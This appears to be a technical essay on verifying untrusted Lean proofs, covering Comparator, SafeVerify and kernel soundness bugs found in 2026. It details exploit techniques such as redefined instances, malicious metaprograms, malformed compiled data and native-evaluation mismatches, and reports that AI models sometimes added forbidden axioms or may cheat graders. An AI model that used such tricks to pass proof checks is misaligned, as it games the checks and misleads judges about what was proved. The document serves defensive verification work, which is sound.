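Pollack divided trust in a formal proof into two questions. A machine can answer the first, "Is it a theorem?", because it is a formal question. The second, "What theorem is it?", is informal, because someone has to compare the formal statement with an idea. The reader makes that comparison by looking at a string of characters, while the checker works with a syntax tree. Pollack argued that readers cannot believe anything the checker reports unless they understand how the two correspond, and that people often overlook this when they treat the kernel as the only critical component. He accepted that extensible notation helps authors, but wanted every system to also have an official syntax that it could both print and parse.

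Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) turned this concern into a testable property, Pollack-consistency. In a message to users of the proof assistant Isabelle, Kubota summarised it as a system "being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". A prover fails the test if it parses a statement it printed as a different statement.

Rute's example shows that Lean fails this test with its default settings. Lean prints the statement of `foo` as `1 + 0 = 0`. In a new file, this text is a false claim about ordinary addition. Directly below `foo`, it still means the original statement because the local instance is in force. The test is therefore useful to a judge only in a file whose notation and instances the author could not influence.

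Pollack-consistency is also weaker than it sounds, because a system that printed "true" as "false" and made the same swap when reading would satisfy it. Kubota therefore listed a second requirement, which Mark Adams calls faithfulness, and thought that probably only less interactive provers could be immune to a malicious user.

Lean's developers have met the printing problem in code that was not written to deceive. *Lean.Meta.Check*, a page of Lean's API documentation, describes two hash tables that differ only in their instances. Lean prints both types as `HashMap Nat Nat`, so it would report that a term has type `HashMap Nat Nat` but should have type `HashMap Nat Nat`. To avoid this, Lean turns on `pp.explicit`, which displays the hidden arguments.

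The same option shows the name `instNatAdd` in Rute's theorem, and the broader `pp.all` shows further details. Neither shows what the instance does, so the reader has to print `instNatAdd` separately and find `Nat.mul` in its definition. The name is little help, since it differs from Lean's `instAddNat` only in the order of its parts. Pasting the explicit statement into a clean file reveals more, because Lean rejects `instNatAdd` there as an unknown name.

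All this assumes that the author has not changed the printing code. A submission can install its own delaborator for any function, which can ignore the display options. The Lean Language Reference notes that some external checkers can print terms in a raw form that is unaffected by changes to the source file's notation. This form is trustworthy but hard to read.

*Future work and open issues*, another chapter of the kernel handbook, explains why nobody has found an easy way to have both. To print familiar notation, a checker would have to reproduce Lean's macros and custom syntax, which would add a lot of code that users have to trust. The alternative is to trust a parser, as Carneiro's Metamath Zero does, but Lean files can change Lean's parser while it is running.

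### Evidence from AI-written proofs

These discussions include no case of a model changing an instance, a notation or a command unprompted to make a theorem easier to prove. People wrote all the examples above. The closest case is the machine-generated submission that assembled the keyword `axiom` from two pieces of text, but its purpose was to hide an assumption, not to change the meaning of a statement.

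In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI exploits of Lean's quirks had been rare so far. A commenter on the post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, who checks AI-written Lean by hand for custom elaborators, had not seen a model attempt one.

These reports are informal and cover only cases that someone noticed. A grader that checks only the build, the axioms and replay would record a theorem like `foo` as a success. A model can put an instance before the theorem if it writes the whole file, but not if it writes only the proof after a fixed statement.

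Training records would provide better evidence. A program could search them for any instance whose symbol and type already have one in the library, and use the kernel to check whether the two are equal by definition. Legitimate duplicates, which authors sometimes add to speed up Lean's instance search, would usually pass. Rute's instance would fail, because multiplication and addition are different functions.

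## Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

A judge can state the theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and have a program compare the submission with this trusted statement. The submission passes if it contains a theorem with the same name and type, its proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. The judge then has to read only the trusted statement, rather than search the submission for changed instances and macros.

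### From an autograder to Comparator

Rob Lewis's autograder is a simple tool of this kind that looks up each required theorem by name. GasStationManager's SafeVerify makes a fuller comparison. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, the program takes two .olean files, one compiled from the trusted statement and one from the submission, and replays both through the kernel. It works only with the replayed declarations, so a metaprogram's changes to the original environment cannot affect the result. For each declaration in the trusted file, the submission must have one with the same name, kind (such as theorem or definition) and type. A definition must also have the same body, unless the trusted version depends on `sorry`. SafeVerify also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

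Compiling a submission runs its author's code, and SafeVerify does not contain that code, so the judge has to. SafeVerify also replays only the submitted file and trusts its imports, so a judge who accepts submissions in several files has to replay the others separately.

In October 2025, Rute (2025) asked in *FRO's new verifier* about a similar tool that Henrik Böving was developing at the Lean FRO. Böving wanted the judge to be able to assume that the submitted file was "arbitrarily evil". The FRO released the tool as Comparator after developing it with feedback from the organisers of AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions on Kaggle. The organisers needed a trustworthy way to grade Lean proofs written by language models.

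| | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Building the submission | The judge does it | In a sandbox |
| What the checker reads | .olean files | Text exported from .olean files |
| Imported files | Trusted | Checked where the proof depends on them |
| Definitions that must match | All complete ones in the trusted file | Those on which the statement depends |
| Permitted axioms | The three standard ones, unless the judge edits the program | Any list the judge supplies |
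| Kernels | Lean's | Lean's and, optionally, nanoda |

### Comparator step by step

Comparator calls the trusted file the challenge and the submission the solution. The judge names both in a short configuration file, along with the theorems to check. For the theorem `four` it could look like this:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["four"],
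  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, which limits the files that a running program can change.
2. It runs a separate program, lean4export, in another sandbox to turn the compiled challenge into text.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
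4. It compares each listed theorem's statement in the two exports, together with every declaration that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
5. It checks that the solution's proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution's exported declarations through the kernel.

Lean runs the solution's metaprograms during the build, so the build needs a sandbox. Without one, a metaprogram could overwrite `Challenge.lean` with an easier theorem or replace Comparator itself. The documented sandbox, a Linux program called landrun, lets the build read any file but write only to `/dev` and the project's `.lake` folder, which holds compiled files. Comparator exports the challenge before building the solution, so a solution that alters the compiled challenge cannot affect its own result. It could still affect the next run in the same folder, so a judge with many submissions should start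 each one from a clean copy.

The judge should also keep reference proofs off the machine, because the build can read any file. A metaprogram that found one could copy it into the solution, and Comparator would correctly accept the result.

The export step protects Comparator from malicious compiled files. Lean loads an .olean file straight into memory and follows its pointers without checking where they lead, so an attacker can craft a file that corrupts the program reading it. If Comparator loaded that file, the attacker might be able to make it report success. Instead, lean4export loads the file in a separate process and sends Comparator the contents as text. An attacker who gained control of lean4export could send any text, but Comparator would still report success only if the text contained the right statement and a proof that the kernel accepts.

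Comparator runs Lean's kernel in its own process. Its developers consider this safe because the worst outcome they expect at this stage is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, and a kernel running elsewhere would accept the same proof.

In October 2025, Böving timed a Comparator run on a recent solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems. It took 20 seconds on one core of a fast desktop processor, with Mathlib already compiled. He told Rute that the tool rechecks Mathlib, but Lean's kernel needs about half an hour for the whole library, so Comparator must have checked only part of it. In the log of a later run by James Hanson, Comparator passes lean4export the names of particular theorems and axioms, so the export presumably contains only the declarations they depend on rather than all of Mathlib.

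### A redefined addition and a missing theorem

To check the theorem with the redefined addition, the judge writes the statement in a file that the author of the submission can't influence:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := sorry

-- Solution.lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Both files build, and the two theorems look the same. But Comparator compares the terms in the exports, and these differ in one place:

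```lean
@instHAdd Nat instAddNat     -- in the challenge
@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd     -- in the solution
```

Comparator rejects the solution in step 4, before it checks the axioms or runs the kernel. The difference in names is enough for the rejection, so Comparator doesn't have to detect that `instNatAdd` is multiplication. Step 4 also rejects the macro that inserts `⟨Nat.mul⟩` directly, a theorem with an extra assumption from a `variable` line, and a theorem that a redefined `theorem` command has turned into `True`.

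A metaprogram could pass a comparison of the two statements alone by replacing the body of `instAddNat` and keeping its name, so Comparator also compares the declarations that the statement uses, including the judge's own definitions. For example, the challenge might define `Big n` as `100 < n` and ask for a proof of `Big 64`, while the solution defines `Big n` as `10 < n`. Both statements are the term `Big 64`, so the difference can be found only by comparing the definitions.

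Some of Lean's basic declarations need this check even if the statement doesn't mention them. For example, the kernel uses built-in routines for arithmetic on natural numbers, so a solution with its own version of `Nat.add` could make the kernel's calculations disagree with the definition. In Rute's thread, Böving conceded that a solution might alter a basic declaration that the challenge never used, though he thought such an attack unlikely. According to the current documentation, Comparator always compares the declarations that the kernel treats specially.

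A missing theorem is easier to detect with Comparator or SafeVerify, because both start from the judge's list of theorems. lean4checker passed the minimised `apply?` example although `f` was absent. Comparator and SafeVerify treat that absence as a failure, which SafeVerify reports as "declaration not found in submission". Böving explained that Comparator doesn't accept a theorem that isn't in the compiled file, whatever made Lean omit it. For proofs as old as DeepSeek's, SafeVerify is more practical because GasStationManager maintains a version for Lean 4.9.0.

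### What the judge still has to trust

Comparator's documentation lists six assumptions:

1. The judge controls or trusts everything that the challenge imports, as well as the project's build configuration.
2. Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, in the same environment.
3. landrun and lean4export are available on the machine.
4. landrun works correctly there, and the solution can't escape from it.
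5. Lean's kernel is correct.
6. The judge isn't running Comparator as a privileged user.

The rule against compiling the solution beforehand confused Boris Alexeev, who has worked on many Erdős problems with AI. He told Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, that he has almost always compiled a solution already because he usually works on it for a long time. Rute answered that authors can compile their own files freely if the challenge is stored somewhere safe, such as a public repository, and someone then runs Comparator on a fresh machine. Böving confirmed that the rule guards against code that modifies the challenge, so it matters most when judging files from strangers or models. Running Comparator on the usual machine is still useful for an author checking honest work.

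landrun needs some care too. The documented command for starting Comparator includes a restriction on local sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate, because landrun has a vulnerability that only Linux 7.1 will fix. A judge who starts Comparator directly loses this protection. Another option is to build the solution on a separate machine and copy over the compiled files, since Comparator doesn't rebuild a solution that is already complete. The judge should still compile the challenge independently, because the solution's build could have altered any copy it had access to.

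The judge can reduce the reliance on Lean's kernel by setting `enable_nanoda` to `true`. Comparator then also sends the exported declarations to nanoda, an independently developed kernel written in Rust, so a false proof passes only if both kernels accept it. An older edition of the Lean Language Reference, now out of date on this point, describes Comparator as using only the official kernel. The newest edition calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI.

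The second kernel is worth having. According to the Lean release notes of August 2026, several newly fixed kernel bugs affected people who used Comparator without an external checker. But a second kernel isn't a complete safeguard, because nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026).

These checks don't help if the trusted statement is wrong. Rute wanted a program to extract a challenge from thousands of lines of AI-written Lean, so that people would only have to read the extract. Böving thought that generating challenges from an untrusted source was an easy mistake to make, because the tool relies on the challenge being trustworthy under all circumstances. Rute replied that many proofs never had a challenge, and that extracting one afterwards may be the best anyone can do. Both points are fair, but an extracted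 challenge is safe only if someone has read it in full, including its definitions, and the judge compiles it in a clean project without the submission's notation.

### Correct proofs that fail the comparison

Comparator can reject a correct proof because it requires the proved statement and the trusted statement to be identical as terms. In *Checking disproofs with comparator*, Olšák (2026) asked how the comparison worked, and Hanson reported, based on the source code, that the names, universe parameters and types must match literally.

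The same source text can produce different terms. Eric Wieser pointed out that Lean sometimes creates auxiliary declarations while elaborating a statement and reuses them later in the file, so the resulting term can depend on what came before. For example, Lean turns a `match` expression, which gives a value case by case, into a call to an auxiliary function named after the theorem being elaborated. If `target` is the only theorem in the challenge, its statement may refer to `target.match_1`. But if the solution first proves a lemma `helper` that contains the same expression, Lean can reuse `helper.match_1` in the statement of `target`. The two statements are then different terms, even though the two functions do the same thing.

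A more lenient tool could accept statements that are equal by definition, meaning the kernel treats them as the same after unfolding definitions and calculating. Joseph Myers noted in Rute's first thread that this would help when different imports lead Lean to equivalent instances by different routes. He added that literal comparison is better when a problem requires the answer in an exact form, such as a numeral.

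The lenient test also rejects some correct proofs. Thomas Zhu reported that the developers of Seed-Prover, a system that writes Lean proofs, had checked whether their final theorems were definitionally equal to the originals. A few correct proofs failed, for example because a standard header included `open Classical`. This line lets Lean use the axiom of choice to treat any proposition as decidable, so a statement elaborated under it may rely on that axiom instead of a procedure that computes the answer. The developers inspected the failures by hand and found no cheating.

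Judges can avoid many of these rejections by writing both copies of the statement themselves. Rute suggested restating the theorem and using the original solution to prove the new version:

```lean
-- Solution.lean, written by the judge
import Submission
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 4 := Submission.target
```

Comparator compares this `target` with the challenge, and the kernel checks whether the submitted theorem proves it. A small difference such as `helper.match_1` no longer matters, because the kernel can unfold both functions. If the submission redefines addition, either its instance changes the judge's statement and the comparison fails, or the statement keeps its meaning and the submitted theorem doesn't prove it. The lean-eval benchmark uses a connecting file of this kind, as Reservoir's *Lean Eval* documents. Solvers write `Submission.lean` and may add helper files, but they don't edit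 the challenge or the connecting file.

In practice, many rejections have a different cause. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, gave sampled problems from six collections to general-purpose coding agents and put the proofs that compiled without `sorry` through SafeVerify:

| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 (13%) |
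| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 (13%) |

Most of the failures came from `native_decide`. Some of the calculations it did were innocuous, such as finding that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. In another case, the entire proof of a Putnam problem was one call to `native_decide`, which counted every possibility. Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms, although Patel had told it not to.

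Proofs that use native evaluation may well be correct, but SafeVerify and Comparator can't check that evaluation any more than leanchecker can. A judge who wanted to permit it would also find it awkward to list the axioms in advance, because the native evaluation tactic has created a separate axiom for each calculation since Lean 4.29. The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to use the tactic. SafeVerify's documentation also mentions a tool that replaces such steps with explicit proofs.

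Patel's counts therefore don't show how often literal comparison rejects a valid proof. Rute suggested measuring this by running Comparator on PutnamBench submissions and on AI proofs of open conjectures, but nobody in these discussions reported a result. The strict rule still makes sense for a final verdict, because a person can examine a rejected proof and repair the mismatch, but is unlikely to re-examine an accepted one.

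### Installation and version limits

Early users found Comparator hard to set up. Rute called the landrun requirement onerous, because landrun runs only on Linux and needs the Go programming language, which nothing else in Lean's ecosystem uses. Hanson's first attempt failed because his project's build file didn't declare `Challenge` and `Solution` as libraries. Böving posted a working example that needed only these lines in addition to the project's usual settings:

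```toml
[[lean_lib]]
name = "Challenge"

[[lean_lib]]
name = "Solution"
```

Hanson then got an error about an "incompatible header" in the compiled challenge. Böving explained that lean4export must use the same Lean version as the project, but the error persisted even when Hanson believed everything was on version 4.27.0-rc1. He got it working that evening by going back to 4.26.0-rc2.

Gross (2025), in *comparator*, hit a different problem with a very small file involving `Quot.sound`. The run stopped because the constant `Eq` hadn't been added to the kernel. Böving suspected the replay code that Comparator had taken from lean4checker. Larger files usually avoid the problem because something else adds `Eq` first. Like the version errors, this fault stops a valid check and doesn't let a false proof through.

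Zhu thought more people would use Comparator if each version of Lean had a matching release. Kim Morrison created the first one in January 2026 and arranged for later Lean releases to include them. By the end of the year Reservoir listed 33 versions, the latest from 14 October for Lean 4.35.0.

Installation has since become easier. Under lean-eval's earlier instructions, solvers had to install the external tools themselves. Its current instructions use `lake comparator`, a command included with Lean, which comes with the exporter and both kernels in matching versions. The only other requirement is bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox program that replaces landrun in this setup.

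People can also run the check through a hosted service, such as Axle's *comparator*, which is slower than Axle's usual proof checker. Its documentation lists support only for Lean 4.21.0, and it ignores requests for any other version, so a correct proof written for another version may fail just because Lean's syntax or library has changed.

### Open definitions and disproofs

Some problems ask for an object as well as a proof. The judge can leave a definition open by writing `sorry` for its body and listing its name under `definition_names` in the configuration file:

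```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solution can define `large` as 38 and prove the inequality with `decide`. Comparator checks that the name, type, universe levels and safety marking of `large` match the challenge, that its definition is well typed and uses only permitted axioms, and that the theorem about it has a valid proof. It doesn't check whether the chosen value is a sensible answer, which is harmless here because any number above 37 satisfies the inequality.

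The documentation gives an example in which this does matter. The challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is true:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, with a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. But a solution can fill the blank with the conjecture itself:

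```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which `Iff.rfl` proves for any proposition. Comparator accepts the solution because the statement matches the challenge and the judge has explicitly allowed the definition to differ. Banning the name `RiemannHypothesis` from the answer wouldn't be enough, since a solution could write out its definition or use an equivalent conjecture. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a human, for every solution with an open definition.

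SafeVerify's rule for unfinished definitions also applies to complete functions that call them. If a complete function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so SafeVerify lets the solution change the bodies of both. A judge who wants to prevent changes to `g` can have it take `f` as an argument.

The judge can avoid the blank if a problem's answer has one natural form. For a numerical answer, Myers suggested putting the correct numeral in the challenge and telling solvers to give theirs in the same form. He said this wouldn't work for one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, because solvers could write the right answer in many legitimate ways. For the Riemann hypothesis, the judge could write two ordinary challenges, one for the conjecture and one for its negation, and accept a proof of either.

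Comparator has no automatic way to accept a disproof. Olšák wanted one for challenges that turn out to be false, and Böving advised writing a second challenge stating the negation. This works for most statements but can fail for those with open universe levels. Such a theorem must hold at every level, so an exception at one level refutes it, but proving the negated theorem requires a refutation at every level. Wieser proposed a separate exit code for a solution that proves the negation.

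Olšák also suggested letting the challenge specify its own test, such as whether an answer is a plain numeral. Böving refused to add either feature or almost any other option. He wanted Comparator's acceptance to have one clear meaning, and worried that critics would set a trivial test and announce that Lean's official judge had accepted nonsense. The restriction is reasonable for a tool that people cite in public, but anyone judging open definitions has to build any additional test separately.

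lean-eval has to deal with this problem because its tasks can include several open definitions and instances as well as theorems. It counts a task as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the solution, although Comparator's own documentation asks for an additional verifier in such cases. The rule is safe only if the theorems in the same task constrain the definitions tightly enough to exclude trivial answers. The person who writes the task has to make sure of that beforehand.

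### Who uses these tools

In December 2025, Rute asked whether anyone used Comparator and assumed that no one did. Alexeev checked his proofs by hand or with a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Zhu replied that the Seed-Prover team had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify. The team had checked that each proof built without errors or `sorry` warnings and that its list of axioms contained only the standard ones, then compared the statements for their final results.

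By late 2026, Comparator was in use on lean-eval, a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems that the Lean project hosts. According to Lean's description of the leaderboard, solutions must be correct and pass Comparator, but they don't have to be readable or reusable. The benchmark always requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept a proof. Before starting Comparator, the benchmark's test program removes the submission's folders from the system's program search path so that the submission can't substitute its own version of a tool.

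SafeVerify is still used alongside it. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it to check some of the solutions on their leaderboard. It also checks proofs for a website of programming problems, a web application for writing verified code with AI, and TheoremMarketplace, which offers bounties for proofs. Its versions for older releases of Lean let people recheck published results, including Seed-Prover's solutions from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

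When a benchmark supports several versions of Lean, a trusted statement may not mean the same thing in each. lean-eval accepts solutions for two versions, each with its own version of Mathlib. Its automated tests check that every problem statement compiles on both, but they don't compare the resulting terms. If a Mathlib definition differs between the two versions, solvers could be proving different theorems under the same name, and Comparator would accept both proofs.

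## Proofs that fool the kernel during replay

Replay and Comparator both rely on a kernel for the final check, so neither helps if the kernel accepts a bad proof. In 2026, people found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept one, often with the help of language models. Some relied on malformed data in a compiled file, and others on bugs in the kernel or in the software it runs on.

### A malformed number

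*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January, contains a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is only a few lines long. lean4checker and SafeVerify both accepted the proof, and its axiom list contained only `propext`.

The proof depends on an object that Lean handles as a natural number, although no natural number has that form in memory. Hanson created it using code marked `unsafe`, which can treat a value of one type as a value of another. A metaprogram then put the object into a definition and submitted that definition to the kernel in the ordinary way, with checking switched on.

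Henrik Böving explained that the object makes the kernel's built-in routines for comparing natural numbers give inconsistent results. The kernel accepted one proof that the number is not less than or equal to a certain bound, and another that the number is not greater than that bound. Every natural number is one or the other, so the proofs contradict each other, and any theorem follows from a contradiction.

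Moving the kernel to a separate process makes no difference here, because an .olean file stores the object as it was in memory. lean4checker loads it and gets the same two answers. Comparator instead gives the kernel text exported by lean4export, which wrote the object as an ordinary number of about 4.3 billion. That number is far below Hanson's bound, so one of the two claims became false and the kernel rejected its proof.

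GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The program was already meant to ban `unsafe` definitions, but it checked for them after replay, which skips them, so the check found none. SafeVerify now checks before replay. It also briefly banned `partial` functions, but made that ban optional because they have legitimate uses in tactics.

The repair catches Hanson's file because the file contains an `unsafe` definition, but someone who edited the bytes of an .olean file could plant a malformed object without one. GasStationManager felt that the kernel should handle bad numbers if it does arithmetic on them natively, while Hanson suspected that checking every declaration for them would slow Lean down. Böving called the numbers a red herring, because an attacker could probably do the same with a bad pointer or a false hash code, the short number that the kernel uses to compare expressions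 quickly. No kernel can guard every pointer it follows, so he saw refusing to load untrusted .olean files as the only consistent defence.

His argument rests on the kernel's assumption that ordinary, safe Lean code built every object it receives. A program that reads exported text makes this assumption hold again, because it builds each object from scratch. SafeVerify's repair is still useful, but a judge who expects deliberate attacks needs the export step.

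Vlad Tsyrklevich wondered who besides AI companies should care. He worried more about his own computer, since reading a proof interactively runs its author's code. Böving answered that automated competitions need this protection, and that a judge nobody can trick is helpful when someone claims online to have broken Lean.

### Kernel bugs and the process boundary

A soundness bug can also make the kernel accept a false proof whose data is well-formed. This matters to a judge mainly if the proof still works after export, because otherwise Comparator rejects it.

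Patrick Hulin found a less serious bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel rejected free variables, which are placeholders that have meaning only inside a larger term, in the bodies of definitions and theorems. It did not reject them in the bodies of opaque declarations, which it checks once and never unfolds afterwards. According to the Lean (2026) release note for version 4.32.1, which fixed the bug on 22 July, an exploit needs a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program has more direct methods available anyway, and the bug does not affect Comparator.

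The next one did, and it became public through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a repository with a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

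Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpts at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

The bug is in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, where the type being defined appears inside another type. An example is a tree whose branches form a list of trees, since the tree type appears inside `List`. To process this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. Some container types have a phantom parameter, one that none of their fields mention. The auxiliary type has no place for the argument supplied for that parameter, so the kernel dropped the argument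 without checking it. An author could put an ill-typed expression there and use the resulting definition to prove `False`.

Lean's frontend checks the argument, so an author who writes the definition as ordinary source code gets an error. The exploit therefore needs a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel. The definition is well-formed data and survives export unchanged, so Comparator's kernel accepts it too.

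The bug affects every Lean version before 4.32.2 and one pre-release of 4.33.0, according to its entry in the public register of security faults, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), which rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. The version range matters more than the score for grading old proofs, because anyone who uses SafeVerify on Lean 4.9.0 to recheck DeepSeek-era proofs is running a kernel with this bug.

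### How the Collatz proof passed two kernels

Kumar's repository also passed Chris Bailey's nanoda, the main external checker for exported Lean proofs. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) reports this without qualification, but the postmortem adds that the version of nanoda was a week old.

nanoda never had the phantom-parameter bug. It did check the vanishing argument, but the old version made a different mistake when it got there. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the first component of a pair, and it names the type of structure it expects. Old versions of nanoda did not verify this name. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault, and Bailey had fixed it a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

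The exploit joins the two faults in a single expression. Lean's kernel never looked at the argument, so the author was free to put anything there, including a projection that old nanoda would wrongly accept. (VulnCheck's entry blames Lean's kernel for the projection fault too. The postmortem, by the developer who fixed the bug, attributes it to nanoda alone.)

Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. De Moura commented publicly, "This is going to keep happening."

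*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that Kumar used the bug deliberately, to help launch a company that relies on a rival, formally verified checker, so this was not a model cheating on its own initiative. It also reports that everyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it cheated. Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether reviewers will continue to catch such proofs. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before they find the flaw. He expects models trained on Lean to keep cheating and to get better at hiding it. Thomas, the metaprogrammer, also expects cheating, but he thinks exploits are brittle and show up when someone examines them in several ways.

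The Collatz exploit supports Thomas's argument. If someone prints the malformed definition as source code and gives it back to Lean, the frontend rejects it. The attacker had to bypass that check to reach the kernel, but a judge can restore the check, and a program could do this for every definition in a submission.

### Faults found in August

The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them fix soundness bugs that affect people who use Comparator with Lean's kernel alone. One is the Collatz bug, and the other involved universe levels and could make the kernel fail to detect that a type might be a proposition.

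Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False` that he had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August. All three need deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, so they mainly affect people who check untrusted proofs.

The kernel often has to decide whether two terms are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal terms, but it can miss an equality, so it may confirm that `a` equals `b` and `b` equals `c` yet fail to confirm that `a` equals `c`. To save time, the kernel used to store terms it had found equal in groups. Once it had confirmed the first two pairs, it would accept the third, so the result of a test could depend on which tests had run before. An OpenAI agent used this to build two exploits in which the rule for calculating with a type did not match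 the rule's stated type. The kernel now stores each pair separately.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a term may not extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel checks for such extraction when it identifies a type as a proposition. If the calculation to identify the type got stuck, the kernel treated the type as not being a proposition and skipped the check, when it should have rejected the term.

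Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for compiled Lean programs, keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object to determine when to free it. With at least 18 GB of free memory, a constructed input could push the count past its maximum, after which Lean freed an object still in use. Someone could extend the resulting memory corruption into a proof of `False`, even though the kernel's rules were correct.

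The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1 mention a related weakness in GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean still used GMP 6.1.2. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0. It also limits any numeral that the kernel computes to 128 MB, which keeps the arithmetic within a well-tested range.

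### A compiled function that disagreed with its definition

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published another tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, as a joke about Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of the real proof. The editor showed blue check marks beside it, even though neither the kernel nor the elaborator had made a mistake.

Many Lean functions have both a logical definition, which the kernel unfolds, and compiled code, which running programs use and which should give the same results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, which cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

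The mismatch alone does not produce a contradiction, because the kernel never runs the compiled code. But the tactic `native_decide` runs that code and adds its result as an axiom. One proof by ordinary evaluation and another by native evaluation then show that the same piece of text is both empty and non-empty. The fault was in Lean's runtime library, and the kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom.

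This axiom appears in the output of `#print axioms` under a name that contains `native_decide`, so a judge who permits only the three standard axioms would reject the proof. If the judge permitted the axiom, a second kernel would add no assurance, because it would also accept the axiom without proof.

Hanson's thread shows an easier way to abuse native evaluation. The `implemented_by` attribute lets authors attach different compiled code to a function, and some graders search the source for it. The string bug didn't need the attribute, because the mismatch between the function and its compiled code was in Lean's own library. A grader therefore has to exclude native evaluation itself.

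Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and a fix for the mismatch five days after the report. Version 4.34.0 includes both fixes.

### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel helps when it doesn't share the first one's mistake. The faults of July and August give a small sample:

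| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Did not share it, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof | Shared it |
| Remembered equalities | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Data inside proofs | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to share it |
| Reference-count overflow | Did not share it | Not reported, but it uses the same runtime |

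With up-to-date versions of both kernels, nanoda would have stopped the known exploits for three of the four bugs. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean has a weaker record because it is less independent of Lean's own kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from Lean's C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Its code for inductive types is a port of the C++ code, so it had the same phantom-parameter bug.

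The Arena is the best public source on how such programs compare. It runs each checker on the same exported files, some of which contain invalid proofs that it should reject. In February 2026, Joachim Breitner counted five separate checkers, of which three were complete kernels. By late 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including some that are variants of others, in languages as unlikely as COBOL and TeX. The three original kernels scored as follows:

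| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Time for Mathlib | Memory for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 (declined 2) | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| Lean4Lean | 97 | 143 (wrongly rejected 7) | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |

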